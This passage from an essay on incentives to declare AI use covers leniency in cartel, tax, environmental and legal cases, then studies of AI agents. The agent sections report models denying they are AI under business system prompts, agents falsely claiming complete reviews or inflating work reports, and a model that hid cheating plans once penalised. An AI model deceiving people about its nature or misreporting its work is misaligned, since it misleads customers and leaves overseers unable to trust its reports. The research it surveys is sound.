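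A newer rule makes a lie easier to identify. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires every paper to contain a section on AI use, which doesn't count towards the page limit. In the suggested wording, authors name the tasks they used AI for and state that they did not use it for the others on a required list, such as proposing hypotheses or interpreting results. An author who follows this wording can't hide AI use on one of those tasks just by leaving a box blank. Surprisingly, authors must declare AI translation, but declaring that AI drafted parts of the paper is only recommended.

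Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia warn that people will declare less if they suspect that a declaration invites scrutiny. If an editor checks only the papers that admit to AI use, the extra questions and delays act as a penalty for declaring, even if the rule sets none. Checking mainly the papers that declare little or nothing, as in Kaplow and Shavell's scheme, avoids this.

For published papers, the usual reference is the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journal editors. According to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*, COPE's 2025 guidance recommends retracting papers for "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence", which it lists with fraud and identity theft as a form of misrepresentation. Because this penalty applies to undisclosed AI use, it gives authors a reason to declare.

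A retraction can come long after publication, so an author has to consider future detectors as well as today's. If there is a 3 percent chance each year that someone discovers the undisclosed AI use and acts on it, the chance over ten years is 26 percent. That could make honesty worthwhile even for an author who is sure to pass the journal's initial checks, if they care about what happens ten years from now.

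Read literally, the guidance groups sound studies whose authors forgot to mention a chatbot's edits with fraudulent ones. But COPE's *Retraction guidelines* (2025) also states that retraction is meant to correct the literature, "not to punish the authors". Editors have milder options such as a correction, which Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* describes as suitable for a small error that doesn't affect the conclusions and involves no misconduct. This could cover a forgotten declaration of language editing.

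If the evidence is inconclusive, the editor can publish an expression of concern, a public notice that warns readers of a possible problem. This avoids retracting an honest author's paper because of a doubtful detector score. But an author who truthfully declared no AI use may be unable to clear up the doubt without old drafts, and Retraction Watch notes that COPE allows the notice to stay permanently.

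## Lower penalties for people who come forward

An enforcer that can't impose a harsher penalty can instead offer *leniency*, a milder penalty for people who report their own violations. For example, an author who left a chatbot out of a declaration would face a milder penalty if they later told the editor. The best evidence on whether leniency works comes from outside AI, mainly from competition law, where authorities use it against cartels (groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers).

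### The race among cartel members

Unlike a tax evader who works alone, cartel members can't keep their offence secret, according to Spagnolo's *Leniency and Whistleblowers in Antitrust*. They have to coordinate and watch one another, so each collects evidence against the rest.

The US Department of Justice began offering leniency in 1978, but officials had so much discretion that a company couldn't predict what it would get by confessing, and very few applied. In 1993 the department made full immunity automatic for the first member to report a cartel that nobody was yet investigating. A company can also get immunity during an investigation if the department still lacks the evidence to win. Members who come later get no immunity. According to Spagnolo, applications increased more than tenfold after the 1993 change.

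Because only the first to report gets immunity, each member has to judge how likely the others are to report. Suppose two companies each face a fine of 10 million euros, q is 10 percent, and each expects another 3 million in profit if the cartel survives. If both keep quiet, each can expect to gain 2 million, which is the profit minus an average fine of 1 million. A company that keeps quiet while its partner reports loses 10 million. A company that reports first pays no fine but makes no further cartel profit. Keeping quiet is therefore better only if the partner has less than a one in six chance of reporting. A rumour that the partner has hired a competition lawyer could be enough to persuade a company to report.

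Real cartels move more slowly than this suggests. Zhou (2016), in *The Dynamics of Leniency Application and the Knock-on Effect of Cartel Enforcement*, counted 338 leniency applications in European Commission decisions from 1996 to 2014. Companies filed 54 percent of them after an investigation had opened, and applications within the same cartel came 32 weeks apart on average. A firm promise of immunity seems to bring companies in earlier. Until February 2002, only 24 percent of the cartels the Commission detected had a member that applied before the investigation started. That share nearly tripled after the Commission guaranteed full immunity to the first company to report before an investigation.

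Companies also confess when they learn that their risk of being caught has risen. Among cartels that shared members, 44 percent of leniency applications came within six months of a raid on another cartel with at least one of the same companies.

### When forgiveness makes the offence cheaper

Leniency can also encourage cartels, just as too large a discount encouraged dumping in the earlier factory example. In *Leniency programs and cartel prosecution*, Motta and Polo (2003) built a model to weigh this danger against the benefits of easier prosecution.

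An example shows the two effects. Suppose the fine is 10 million euros for each member, and the authority investigates one cartel in five each year and proves half of those cases. Each member then pays an average of 1 million euros a year. If the authority cuts the fine to 4 million for members who confess once an investigation opens, they all confess, because fighting the case would cost them 5 million on average. The average yearly fine then falls to 800,000 euros, so a cartel that brings each member 900,000 euros a year becomes worth joining.

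But the authority now stops every cartel it investigates instead of half of them, and each case takes less work. If that lets it investigate 30 percent of cartels, the average fine rises to 1.2 million euros and the same cartel is no longer profitable.

Motta and Polo find that the benefits of leniency outweigh its drawbacks when the authority has too few resources to prevent cartels by other means. They suggest that permanent tax amnesties may likewise help an authority that couldn't stop evasion anyway, even though they can reduce compliance. In their model, leniency has to remain available after an investigation opens, because before then the risk of being caught is too low for companies to confess.

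Spagnolo attributes that last result to the unrealistic assumption that the authority can't convict a company once it has broken with the cartel. If the authority can still convict it, a company that wants to undercut its partners has good reason to report them at the same time, and immunity makes undercutting them safer.

Most people who hide AI use have no partners to inform on. Leniency mainly reduces their penalty, so the danger that Motta and Polo describe is greater for them.

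### Evidence from prosecutions and the laboratory

A large number of confessions is weak evidence that leniency works. The authority could be catching more cartels, or companies could be forming more of them. A policy that stopped all cartels would produce no confessions. Spagnolo and Marvão, in *Cartels and Leniency*, warn that an authority can use generous discounts to win many convictions while deterring fewer cartels.

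Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, tried to get around this by studying the timing of 20 years of US cases. If leniency works, discoveries should jump after a reform, as existing cartels come to light, and then fall as fewer new ones form. The cases fitted that pattern. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2009) report in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust* that Miller's estimates imply leniency cut the rate of cartel formation by 52 percent and raised the detection rate by 62 percent.

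These figures are inferences about unobserved cartels. Levenstein and Suslow studied more than 500 cartels that the United States prosecuted between 1961 and 2013. They found no significant effect of the stronger amnesty policy on how soon cartels broke up, but they found some association between the policy and fewer cartels forming.

In a laboratory, researchers can count every cartel. In an experiment published in 2012, Bigoni and colleagues had 390 people in Stockholm and Rome play competing companies in pairs. Two players who agreed to discuss prices counted as a cartel. Each then set a price alone. They earned 100 points each at the competitive price and 180 each at the best joint price, but a player who undercut that joint price could earn 296 and leave the partner with 20.

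Players could report the cartel secretly before their partner saw their price, or openly afterwards. An unreported cartel had a 10 percent chance of detection in each round, with a fine of 200 points per player if it was detected. With leniency, a player who reported alone paid no fine. In another version, that player also received the partner's fine as a reward.

| | No ban | Fines only | Leniency | Reward |
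|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs without a cartel that formed one, per round | 72% | 32% | 18% | 22% |
| Rounds in which a pair had a cartel | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Cartels that a member reported, per round | – | 9% | 51% | 94% |

Leniency more than halved the time pairs of players spent in cartels, compared with fines alone. Much of this drop came from players betraying their partners. Under leniency, players who undercut their partner also secretly reported the cartel 70 percent of the time, but they almost never did so when reporting brought the full fine.

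However, the cartels that survived leniency were more stable. In the 2009 version of the analysis, Bigoni and colleagues report an average cartel price of 7.0 under leniency and 5.0 with no ban, compared with a competitive price of 3. Average prices across all pairs were about the same in both groups. Leniency reduced the offence but not the harm to customers, and only the reward lowered prices.

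### Polluters who report themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) deals with companies that usually acted alone. Under its 1995 Audit Policy, it waives the whole punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own regular checks, reports it within 21 days, corrects it and meets several other conditions. A company that finds the violation by chance can have the punitive part cut by 75 percent. In both cases, the company must report the violation before an inspector or a complaint would probably have exposed it.

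The EPA can still collect whatever the company gained by breaking the rule. Suppose a factory saves $50,000 by installing a filter late, and the punitive part of the fine would be $100,000. If the EPA waived both amounts, every factory could delay the filter, confess and keep the savings. Taking back the $50,000 means that a factory gains nothing by delaying and then confessing, but it also gives offenders less reason to confess. A factory that the EPA catches pays $150,000, so confessing costs less on average than staying silent only if q, the chance of being caught, is more than one third.

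Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves under the policy if the EPA had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them. Like Zhou's finding about raids, this shows that an offer of leniency attracts people who have just been reminded that somebody is checking.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that facilities that had reported themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also shifted inspections away from these facilities, which seems reasonable given the improvement. But companies chose whether to report, so some of the improvement may have come from managers who had already decided to clean up.

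The violations that companies report themselves tend to be minor. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) compared self-reported violations with those the EPA found and saw more paperwork failures and fewer illegal emissions among the self-reported ones. A journal that invited authors to correct old declarations might likewise hear mostly about grammar checks. Those corrections would still be useful to readers, but the editor shouldn't conclude that authors who had a chatbot write their discussion sections had come forward too.

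### Hidden bank accounts

Offshore tax evaders' banks often knew about the evasion. In February 2009 the Swiss bank UBS admitted helping Americans to evade tax and agreed to give US authorities the names of some clients. The following month the IRS opened a disclosure programme. Participants paid their back tax, interest and a penalty of 20 percent of the account's highest balance, and could normally expect to avoid prosecution. People whose accounts the IRS already knew about could not join.

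The IRS ran several such programmes until 2018, each with a higher penalty than the last. The penalty rose to 25 percent in 2011 and 27.5 percent in 2012. From 2014, it was 50 percent for clients of banks that the government had publicly identified as under investigation. Repeated amnesties encourage people to wait for the next one, and the rising penalties helped counter this.

Suppose an evader with a $1 million account would face $1 million in civil penalties if caught. Leaving aside back tax and the threat of prison, coming forward at a 20 percent penalty costs less on average than staying silent if q, the chance of being caught, is above 20 percent. If the penalty is 27.5 percent, q has to be above 27.5 percent. Someone who comes forward later pays more, but by then the banks have handed over more names and q has risen.

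The IRS counted more than 56,000 people who joined the program and paid a total of $11.1 billion. About 18,000 came forward in 2011, the busiest year, and only 600 in 2017.

Many others began to list their accounts on their tax returns without admitting that they had hidden them before. *Taxing Hidden Wealth* (Johannesen et al., 2020) estimates that enforcement led about 50,000 people to disclose accounts worth some $100 billion, and that most did so in this way, outside the programmes. An author who has concealed AI use could likewise declare it in the next paper without correcting the last one. Future declarations would become more accurate, but the improvement would not show up in a count of confessions, and the old papers would still mislead readers.

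### Meta's rule of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 Meta announced a form of leniency for people who post undeclared AI content on Facebook and Instagram. Creators must label realistic AI-made images, video and audio, though the rule exempts obviously unreal content and images with minimal edits. When Meta detects an unlabelled post, it tells the creator and limits the post's reach. The creator can regain eligibility for recommendations by adding the label or asking for a review, according to *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

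Meta's previous rule was narrower. On a help page, the company required labels for realistic video and audio but not for images, and said only that there "may be penalties" for a missing label. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, had criticised the company in *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* for relying too much on users' own disclosures.

For a single post, the penalty F is the temporary loss of reach. Suppose a video would earn 1,000 euros without a label and 800 with one, so D is 200. Meta detects the AI and limits the video's reach, and the creator adds the label two days later. The video loses 60 euros during those two days, so F is 60. Under the condition derived earlier, D ≤ q(D + F), declaring at the start is the cheaper choice only if q is at least 77 percent. If q is 50 percent, F has to be at least 200 euros. If q is 20 percent,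 F has to be at least 800 euros, which is everything the labelled video could earn.

Even this flatters the rule, because it assumes that a creator who is caught loses all of D. A video may earn much of its money before Meta notices it. Let s be the share of D that the creator has already avoided by then. Being caught costs only the remaining (1 − s)D, plus F, so the condition becomes

D ≤ q((1 − s)D + F),

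and the penalty has to satisfy F ≥ D(1 − q)/q + sD. The table gives the smallest sufficient penalty, in euros, when D is 200.

| Detection probability | Caught at once (s = 0) | Caught halfway (s = 0.5) | Caught late (s = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 1 | 0 | 100 | 180 |
| q = 0.5 | 200 | 300 | 380 |
| q = 0.2 | 800 | 900 | 980 |

If Meta catches every video but only halfway through its earning life, a 60-euro loss is still too small to stop the creator from earning more by waiting for the notice. Speed therefore matters as well as accuracy. Meta could also withhold the extra money that a video earned while it was unlabelled, as the EPA takes back the gains from late compliance. That would remove the sD term, though F would still have to be large enough to make up for the videos that Meta never finds.

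Meta limits the accounts of people who keep waiting to disclose. It will stop recommending repeat offenders to new accounts, and *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Facebook will restrict the whole profile or Page. This can be a much larger loss than two days' reach.

The account limit mainly threatens people who post often. Suppose it comes with the third undeclared video that Meta finds, q is 20 percent, and F is 60 euros for each video caught before then. Hiding the AI in one video saves the creator 148 euros on average. A creator who always hides it would reach the limit after 15 AI videos on average, which takes about 15 years at one video a year and about two weeks at one a day. But a creator who cares only about money would hide AI use until Meta had caught two videos, which takes ten on average, and would then label everything. Keeping the threshold secret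 makes this harder to plan.

The rule could also produce false claims of AI use. Suppose Meta wrongly flags a video that a creator filmed by hand. If a review would take several days and cost the creator 150 euros in lost views, and an AI label would cost 100 euros over the rest of the video's life, the creator saves money by accepting the false label. Fast reviews would protect honest creators better than lower penalties for admitting AI use.

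D may be small for some accounts. Instagram introduced a label for AI creators in May and said it would not affect how its algorithm distributed their posts, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*. If Meta treats labelled posts the same way, creators lose only through viewers' own reactions. Harrison Dupré doubts that Meta will enforce the new rule well, because its platforms already carry a lot of realistic AI content that it has failed to remove.

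### Lawyers who admit it and lawyers who don't

Courts have had to decide how much an admission should reduce the penalty when lawyers file documents citing judgments that an AI tool made up. Lawyers may generally use AI, so the offence is failing to check its output. Lying about where the false citations came from can make the lawyer's position worse.

In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a federal lawsuit in Wyoming, eight of the nine cases cited in a motion did not exist. When the judge asked about them, the lawyers withdrew the motion, admitted that one of them had used AI, and paid the other side's costs of responding. In February 2025 the judge fined the lawyer who had drafted the motion $3,000 and removed him from the case. The judge also fined two colleagues who had signed it without checking it $1,000 each, but gave all three credit for their honesty and for putting things right before any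 ruling on sanctions.

In February 2026, a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian*. It found that she had used AI to write much of a brief, had not checked it, and had then given evasive and misleading answers about what had happened. The court said it would probably have imposed a lighter sanction if she had accepted responsibility and been more forthcoming.

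The evasive lawyer was fined less than the candid lawyer in Wyoming, but the two courts were judging different mistakes under different powers. The judges' comments on candour are better evidence of whether it lowers penalties than the size of the fines, though judges can't know exactly what they would have imposed if the lawyer had behaved differently.

An admission doesn't always help much. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a federal case in Alabama, a lawyer admitted that he had added citations from ChatGPT without checking them, and apologised. But in July 2025 the judge publicly reprimanded him and two colleagues, disqualified them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She thought that fines and embarrassment were not stopping other lawyers from doing the same. Her reasoning illustrates the danger in Motta and Polo's model. If lawyers can expect mercy after an apology, they have less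 reason to check their citations.

In all three cases, somebody else had found the false citations before the lawyers admitted anything. By then, a denial was unlikely to work because anyone can look up whether a judgment exists. An author who hid a chatbot's help with an argument is much more likely to get away with lying again when accused, so a small reduction in the penalty may not be enough to persuade them to admit it.

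US federal courts also have a more formal kind of leniency. Under the main rule on improper filings, a party that wants sanctions must first send its motion to the opponent, who can avoid the motion by withdrawing or correcting the document within 21 days. Like Meta's notice, this corrects the record quickly but gives a careless lawyer little reason to check before somebody complains. Judges can still impose sanctions on their own initiative, so lawyers can't fully rely on this protection.

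### Coming forward before anyone asks

Someone who deliberately hides AI use has already decided they are better off staying silent, so an offer to declare later on the same terms won't attract them unless something changes. People come forward later because they feel guilty, learn that they misunderstood the rule, or find that they are more likely to be caught. A publisher that buys a better detector could therefore announce that it will rescan old papers in three months and accept corrections without penalty until then. The IRS programmes worked in much the same way when banks began to hand over names.

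ICML could have let reviewers who broke its ban on AI take back their reviews and rewrite them by hand instead of losing a submission. Suppose losing a submission is as bad for a reviewer as 200 hours of extra work, and rewriting the reviews would take 20 hours. If q, the chance of being caught, is 17 percent, the expected loss from staying silent is 34 hours, so the reviewer would do better to come forward. If q is 9 percent, the expected loss is 18 hours, so the reviewer would keep quiet. The offer would hardly encourage anyone to break the ban, because a reviewer who accepted it would still have to write the reviews by hand.

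Cartel-style immunity could help when several people know about the AI use. For example, a journal could promise not to penalise the first co-author who reports an undeclared chatbot. But a co-author who speaks up usually loses a publication, whereas a cartel member can profit at once by undercutting its partners. The incentive to report is stronger for someone who has left the laboratory or never wanted the AI involved, and for a designer whose agency uses AI but tells clients that it draws everything by hand.

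Rewards can persuade insiders to accept large personal risks. Bradley Birkenfeld, a former UBS banker, told US authorities how the bank helped clients hide money. He went to prison for his part in it, and in 2012 the IRS paid him $104 million. No journal could offer a comparable reward, but a government enforcing a labelling law could pay informants a share of the fines.

A reward or immunity also gives people a reason to make false accusations. A co-author in a dispute over credit could claim that a colleague's section came from a chatbot. A journal would need to ask the accuser for evidence, such as the chat log or an email discussing the AI's draft, and give the accused author a chance to respond.

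## What AI systems say when asked whether they are AI

In the cases so far, a person decided whether to admit that AI was involved. Increasingly, AI agents answer that question too. An *agent* is a system that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser. A company's agent may reply to a customer's complaint, then answer when the customer asks whether a human is reading it. A programmer's agent may fix a bug, write the accompanying note and answer the project's question about AI use. The agent's *principal*, the person or organisation it acts for, may never see the question.

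An agent has no income or reputation of its own to lose, so D and F affect only the principal, who chooses the agent and writes its instructions. To answer truthfully, the agent needs an accurate record of what it did, a trained tendency to report it, and no instructions to say otherwise.

A travel company's AI agent might tell a customer, "I'm Marcus, and I checked all six hotels." If it checked only four and has lost its record of the search, it doesn't have the information to answer correctly. If it still has the record, its training is at fault. If the company told it to call itself Marcus and never mention AI, the company is responsible for that part of the answer. Researchers can separate these causes by changing the instructions while keeping the model and the question the same.

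### Asking directly

In *Disclosure by Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) asked six text models 20 versions of questions such as "Are you a human?" They varied the *system prompt*, the standing instructions a business gives a model before a conversation starts.

When the prompt described the model only as a helpful assistant, most models said they were AI almost every time. When it gave them a human name and age, most did so less than half the time. When it also told them not to say they were AI, every model disclosed in fewer than 1.5 percent of cases. Adding "Always disclose you are AI when asked" to that prompt still left the rate below 25 percent.

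Those models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, are now old. *REALITYTEST* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, covers some newer ones and uses questions from real people. The researchers asked 784 people in 49 countries to imagine they weren't sure whether they were talking to a human, and to write or record what they would say next to find out. Participants replied in five languages.

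People directly asked whether the other party was an AI in only 31 percent of the replies. In others, they asked "Are you married?", requested a video call, or told the other party to ignore its instructions and provide a pancake recipe. More than a third of the replies contained no test of the other party's identity. People asked directly less often in scenarios involving dating, social media or financial scams. On a dating app, the question could offend a real match.

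The researchers then put the direct questions to 17 text models in roles such as a bank's customer service agent, with no instructions about disclosure. The share of answers disclosing that the model was AI ranged from 8 percent for Mistral Large to 92 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5. It was 13 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 86 percent for its later GPT-5.1, so a company can improve a great deal between models. But it was only 66 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 30 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Rates for six speech models ranged from 10 to 57 percent. All these developers have since released newer models, which neither experiment covers.

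The text models' answers varied more with the wording of the question than with the model, and the language it was asked in made little difference. Even Haiku 4.5 disclosed that it was an AI only about 40 percent of the time when asked the least effective questions. A developer who tests a model with a few neatly worded questions could therefore badly misjudge how it will answer customers.

The researchers also gave the models that disclosed most often the instruction "Never say you are AI." Their disclosure rates fell to between 3 and 27 percent. Opus 4.6 disclosed that it was AI nearly 90 percent of the time when it had no role to play, but less than 5 percent of the time with this instruction.

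If a business gives its agent that instruction, 31 percent of customers ask directly, and 5 percent of those get a truthful answer, only about 1.6 percent of conversations expose the AI. Even if each of those customers complained and the regulator acted every time, F would have to be more than 60 times D. But in 100 independent conversations, the chance that at least one customer gets the truth is about 79 percent, so a business that hides an agent from thousands of customers is much more likely to be exposed than a scammer who makes a handful of calls, who will probably go undetected.

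### Invented careers

A model can also give a false impression when nobody asks directly whether it is AI. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) tested 16 freely downloadable models with system prompts that gave them human careers. One prompt began "You are a renowned neurosurgeon with 25 years of experience." Diep asked each model how it had acquired its expertise, then asked three more questions about its reasoning, limits and self-knowledge. An answer counted as disclosure if the model acknowledged being AI, even indirectly, for example by mentioning training data.

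| Role in the system prompt | Disclosure at the first question | Average over four questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.8% |
| Financial adviser | 35.4% | 60.1% |
| Restaurant owner | 0.6% | 34.3% |
| Classical musician | 1.2% | 26.5% |
| Neurosurgeon | 3.8% | 24.0% |

The first row shows that the models could describe themselves correctly. When assigned a career, some instead claimed to have a medical degree and to have performed thousands of operations. Larger models were not reliably more open about being AI than smaller ones.

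Diep then added a sentence to the neurosurgeon prompt. "Always prioritize honesty" raised average disclosure only from 22.7 to 26.2 percent. "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" raised it to 66.6 percent, but the effect varied widely between models, and a few barely changed or disclosed less.

In Gausen and colleagues' test, a similar sentence had much less effect because the same prompt also told the model to hide that it was AI. Explicit permission to disclose can therefore help a business that gave its agent a human career without thinking about disclosure, but it does little to protect customers from a business that wants to deceive them.

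The models Diep tested date from May 2024 to August 2025, so the percentages may not apply to current ones. Nobody in the experiment asked the models outright whether they were AI, and a model that stays in character when asked about its career has not necessarily been trained to deny being AI.

### Role-play, privacy and sincere questions

Gausen and colleagues argue that developers should train models to say they are AI whenever a user asks directly. A business can leave an "AI assistant" label off its chat window, and a phone call can't display one. Software that detects synthetic speech is hard to run during a live call. A trained response would be present wherever the model is deployed, but in their tests, models did not yet disclose reliably.

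One objection is that many people want a fictional companion or game opponent to stay in character. Gausen and colleagues answer by distinguishing identity from role. A companion model can say yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" because that is a role it can play, but it should never say yes to "Are you a human?" Disclosure happens only when the user asks, so it need not interrupt the rest of the story.

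The question can also be part of a story. A player's detective may ask a suspect, "Are you even human?" and want the suspect's answer. Requiring disclosure only for sincere questions would protect the scene, but the model would then have to judge sincerity. One useful clue is who set up the fiction. The player knows that the suspect is a character, but a bank customer talking to "Marcus" has not agreed to a fiction. If the model can't tell, it should disclose that it is an AI, because spoiling a scene does much less harm than leading someone to send money to an invented fiancé.

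The privacy objection is that disclosure can reveal something the principal wants to keep private. Someone with dyslexia may use an agent to write letters and not want every recipient to know. In a live conversation, the agent can usually say that it is AI without saying why its principal uses it. This is harder in a letter under the principal's own name, because the use of AI may itself be what the principal wants to keep private. If no rule requires a declaration, the agent could decline to answer, though recipients may take this as a yes. Declining would still be better than a denial, which would make the recipient believe something false. Under a duty to declare, the recipient's interest in knowing takes priority over the principal's privacy.

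Disclosure on request also does not help people who never think to ask. A parent who hears a cloned voice begging for ransom money is unlikely to ask whether it is AI.

### What agents disclose by default

People who don't ask depend on what agents disclose unprompted. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined public information about 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. For 21 of the agents, they found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that the agent was AI. Companies that sell agents to other businesses generally leave disclosure to those customers.

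Agents can also identify themselves to websites automatically. Seven of the 30 agents had published stable technical identifiers that a website could check. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so a site can verify that a visit came from it. Six agents used identifiers resembling an ordinary Chrome browser and connected from home or local internet addresses, so their visits looked like a person's. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer says that website operators can no longer tell human visitors from legitimate agents or from bots copying their content.

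Perplexity, which makes the browser agent Comet, argues that an AI assistant fetching a page for someone works just like a human assistant. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. A shop has reason to care whether a visitor is a person or an agent, since one person can send out hundreds of agents at once.

Staufer and colleagues based the index on documentation and didn't test the agents, so some of the 21 may identify themselves as AI even though their makers haven't said so. The data also predate the start of the EU's transparency duties, which include telling people when they are dealing with an AI system.

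### Rules that the agent has to find

Open-source software projects, which accept code from volunteers, show how agents respond to written rules that require them to disclose that they are AI. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026) found that 60 of 118 such projects' AI policies required disclosure. These rules often call for more than the statement "I am an AI". According to *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026), they most often call for a description of how the contributor used AI, and next most often for the name of the agent. Some also call for a statement of how much of the work the agent did.

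In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) gave four agents real bugs from 49 projects with rules on AI contributions. Each agent had to fix the bug and write the accompanying description. Where the rules required disclosure, the researchers counted an answer as correct only if it named the company whose AI had done the work.

| Help given to the agent | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
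|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 17% | 40% | 37% |
| A reminder that AI rules exist | 14% | 31% | 60% | 37% |
| The rule itself, quoted | 20% | 60% | 76% | 77% |
| A correction after breaking the rule | 81% | 55% | 96% | 97% |

Each figure comes from about 30 attempts, so small differences mean little. The large gains in the last two rows suggest that much of the initial nondisclosure occurred because the agents hadn't read the rule. Across all the kinds of rule tested, the agents opened the relevant policy file in only 3.5 percent of unaided attempts in which the software hadn't loaded the rule. A project that puts its rule on the submission form should therefore get more declarations than one that keeps it in a separate document.

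GPT-5.3-Codex often named the wrong company even after the correction. An agent may have no reliable record of which model it runs on, and a reminder can't supply one. The software that runs the agent could fill in the name instead.

In 118 valid attempts, no agent declined unaided to contribute to a project that bans AI work. When the researchers quoted the ban, only GPT-5.5 ever declined, in 3 of 30 attempts. An agent can obey a duty to declare by adding a sentence to its submission, but to obey a ban it must refuse the task the user assigned. Agents therefore seem even less suited than people to pledges of non-use. ICML's ban on AI in reviewing at least persuaded some reviewers to do without it.

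### Describing the work accurately

A useful declaration describes what the AI did, but agents often describe their own work inaccurately. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review collections of files, for example to find security problems in billing software, and to explain how they did it. The researchers compared each report with the log of what the agent had read. They counted a file as covered if even one line unique to it appeared in anything the agent read, including search results.

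Even by this generous standard, the agents missed at least one file in 68 percent of attempts. In just over half of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have covered everything. It did not mention the gap in more than a quarter of them, and admitted it in only a fifth. The table shows the outcomes of 100 attempts by each of five models.

| | Covered every file | Admitted a gap | Left the gap out | Falsely claimed full coverage |
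|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok-4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |

These models are much newer than those in the identity experiments, so the problem has not disappeared as models have improved. Lack of information is an unlikely explanation for the false claims, because the agent's own record contradicted each one. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that sound complete, though they didn't test this. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents increased coverage, but at least 83 percent of each model's remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading.

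The false claims could hide real failures. Agents that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58 percent of the defects the researchers had planted, while agents that covered every file missed 32 percent.

Results are better on short coding tasks. In an experiment with more than 500 steps, *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) found only 13 confirmed cases of agents overstating what they had completed. Claude Code and Codex ran the tests before their final message in all 288 steps with readable logs. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent set-ups small repositories in which a shortcut would look like a finished job. Most never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut, and the worst did so in 2 of 12 attempts.

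The difference is likely because agents usually finish a short task, so their reports of finishing it are true. Smyth and colleagues chose long, tedious reviews because simpler ones didn't reliably produce false claims. Their percentages are therefore a warning about long projects, in which a principal is least able to check each step, rather than a description of agents' work in general.

The low-cost tests also covered users who insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash went along every time without mentioning the contradiction, while Claude Code and Kimi K3 never went along without mentioning it. This matters for declarations because a user may tell an agent, "I wrote this myself, so answer no." The tests didn't include that instruction, but an agent that accepts other false statements from its user may accept this one.

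Evidence from ordinary use falls between the two extremes. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the logs and found that 37 percent contained at least one claim that was false or went beyond the evidence. In a separate set of cases, one agent reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" when the healthy result came from an older version of the program.

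Most such errors would not make a statement about AI use false. Among 339 claims that users challenged and agents then withdrew or corrected, 69 percent overstated how well the work had succeeded. Only 4 percent misreported whether or when the agent had taken an action or what the action had changed, and 1 percent named the wrong source for information. These last two kinds of error matter most for a declaration, and they are probably more common than the figures suggest, because users can easily see that a program still crashes but may never notice that an agent didn't open a document it cites.

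An agent can report that it drafted two sections of an article, but it can't tell from its own log whether an editor later read them carefully. If it adds "reviewed by a human" to satisfy the EU's exception for edited text, it is guessing unless someone has given it evidence of the review.

Logs make claims about the agent's own actions much easier to check. Yang and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim in a report with the log of the preceding work. It caught 87 percent of the false or unsupported claims, and 91 percent of its flags were correct. A journal or customer that receives only the finished work and the agent's statement can't run this check.

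## Making an AI agent's declaration reliable

A person declares AI use if D ≤ q(D + F) + L, where L is the person's own aversion to lying. An agent has nothing of its own to lose, so D and F are both zero for it, and it may have no equivalent of L. If L is also zero, the condition becomes 0 ≤ 0, which holds whatever the agent answers, so even certain detection gives it no reason to tell the truth.

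Penalties can still influence what agents say, but only indirectly. During training, a low score makes a model less likely to repeat a behaviour. After training, a penalty can fall on the agent's principal, on the developer that trained the model, or on the *operator*, the company that runs the agent as a product and writes its standing instructions.

### Training a model to report its faults

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Suppose a coding model skips a test. Its answer gets 10 points if the grader doesn't notice and 4 if the grader does. If the model admits that it skipped the test, it gets 4 points, so D is 6 points. If the grader notices one skipped test in five, it has to deduct another 24 points each time it notices a hidden one for honesty to score as well as silence on average. Without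 that penalty, training makes the model more likely to hide skipped tests.

OpenAI researchers saw a similar effect in 2025, when they penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat. The model learned to leave out the plans and often went on cheating.

In December 2025, OpenAI published a training method that sets D to zero. After answering, the model is asked to write a second text, called a confession, listing the instructions it should have followed and stating whether it followed them. A grader scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the answer's score.

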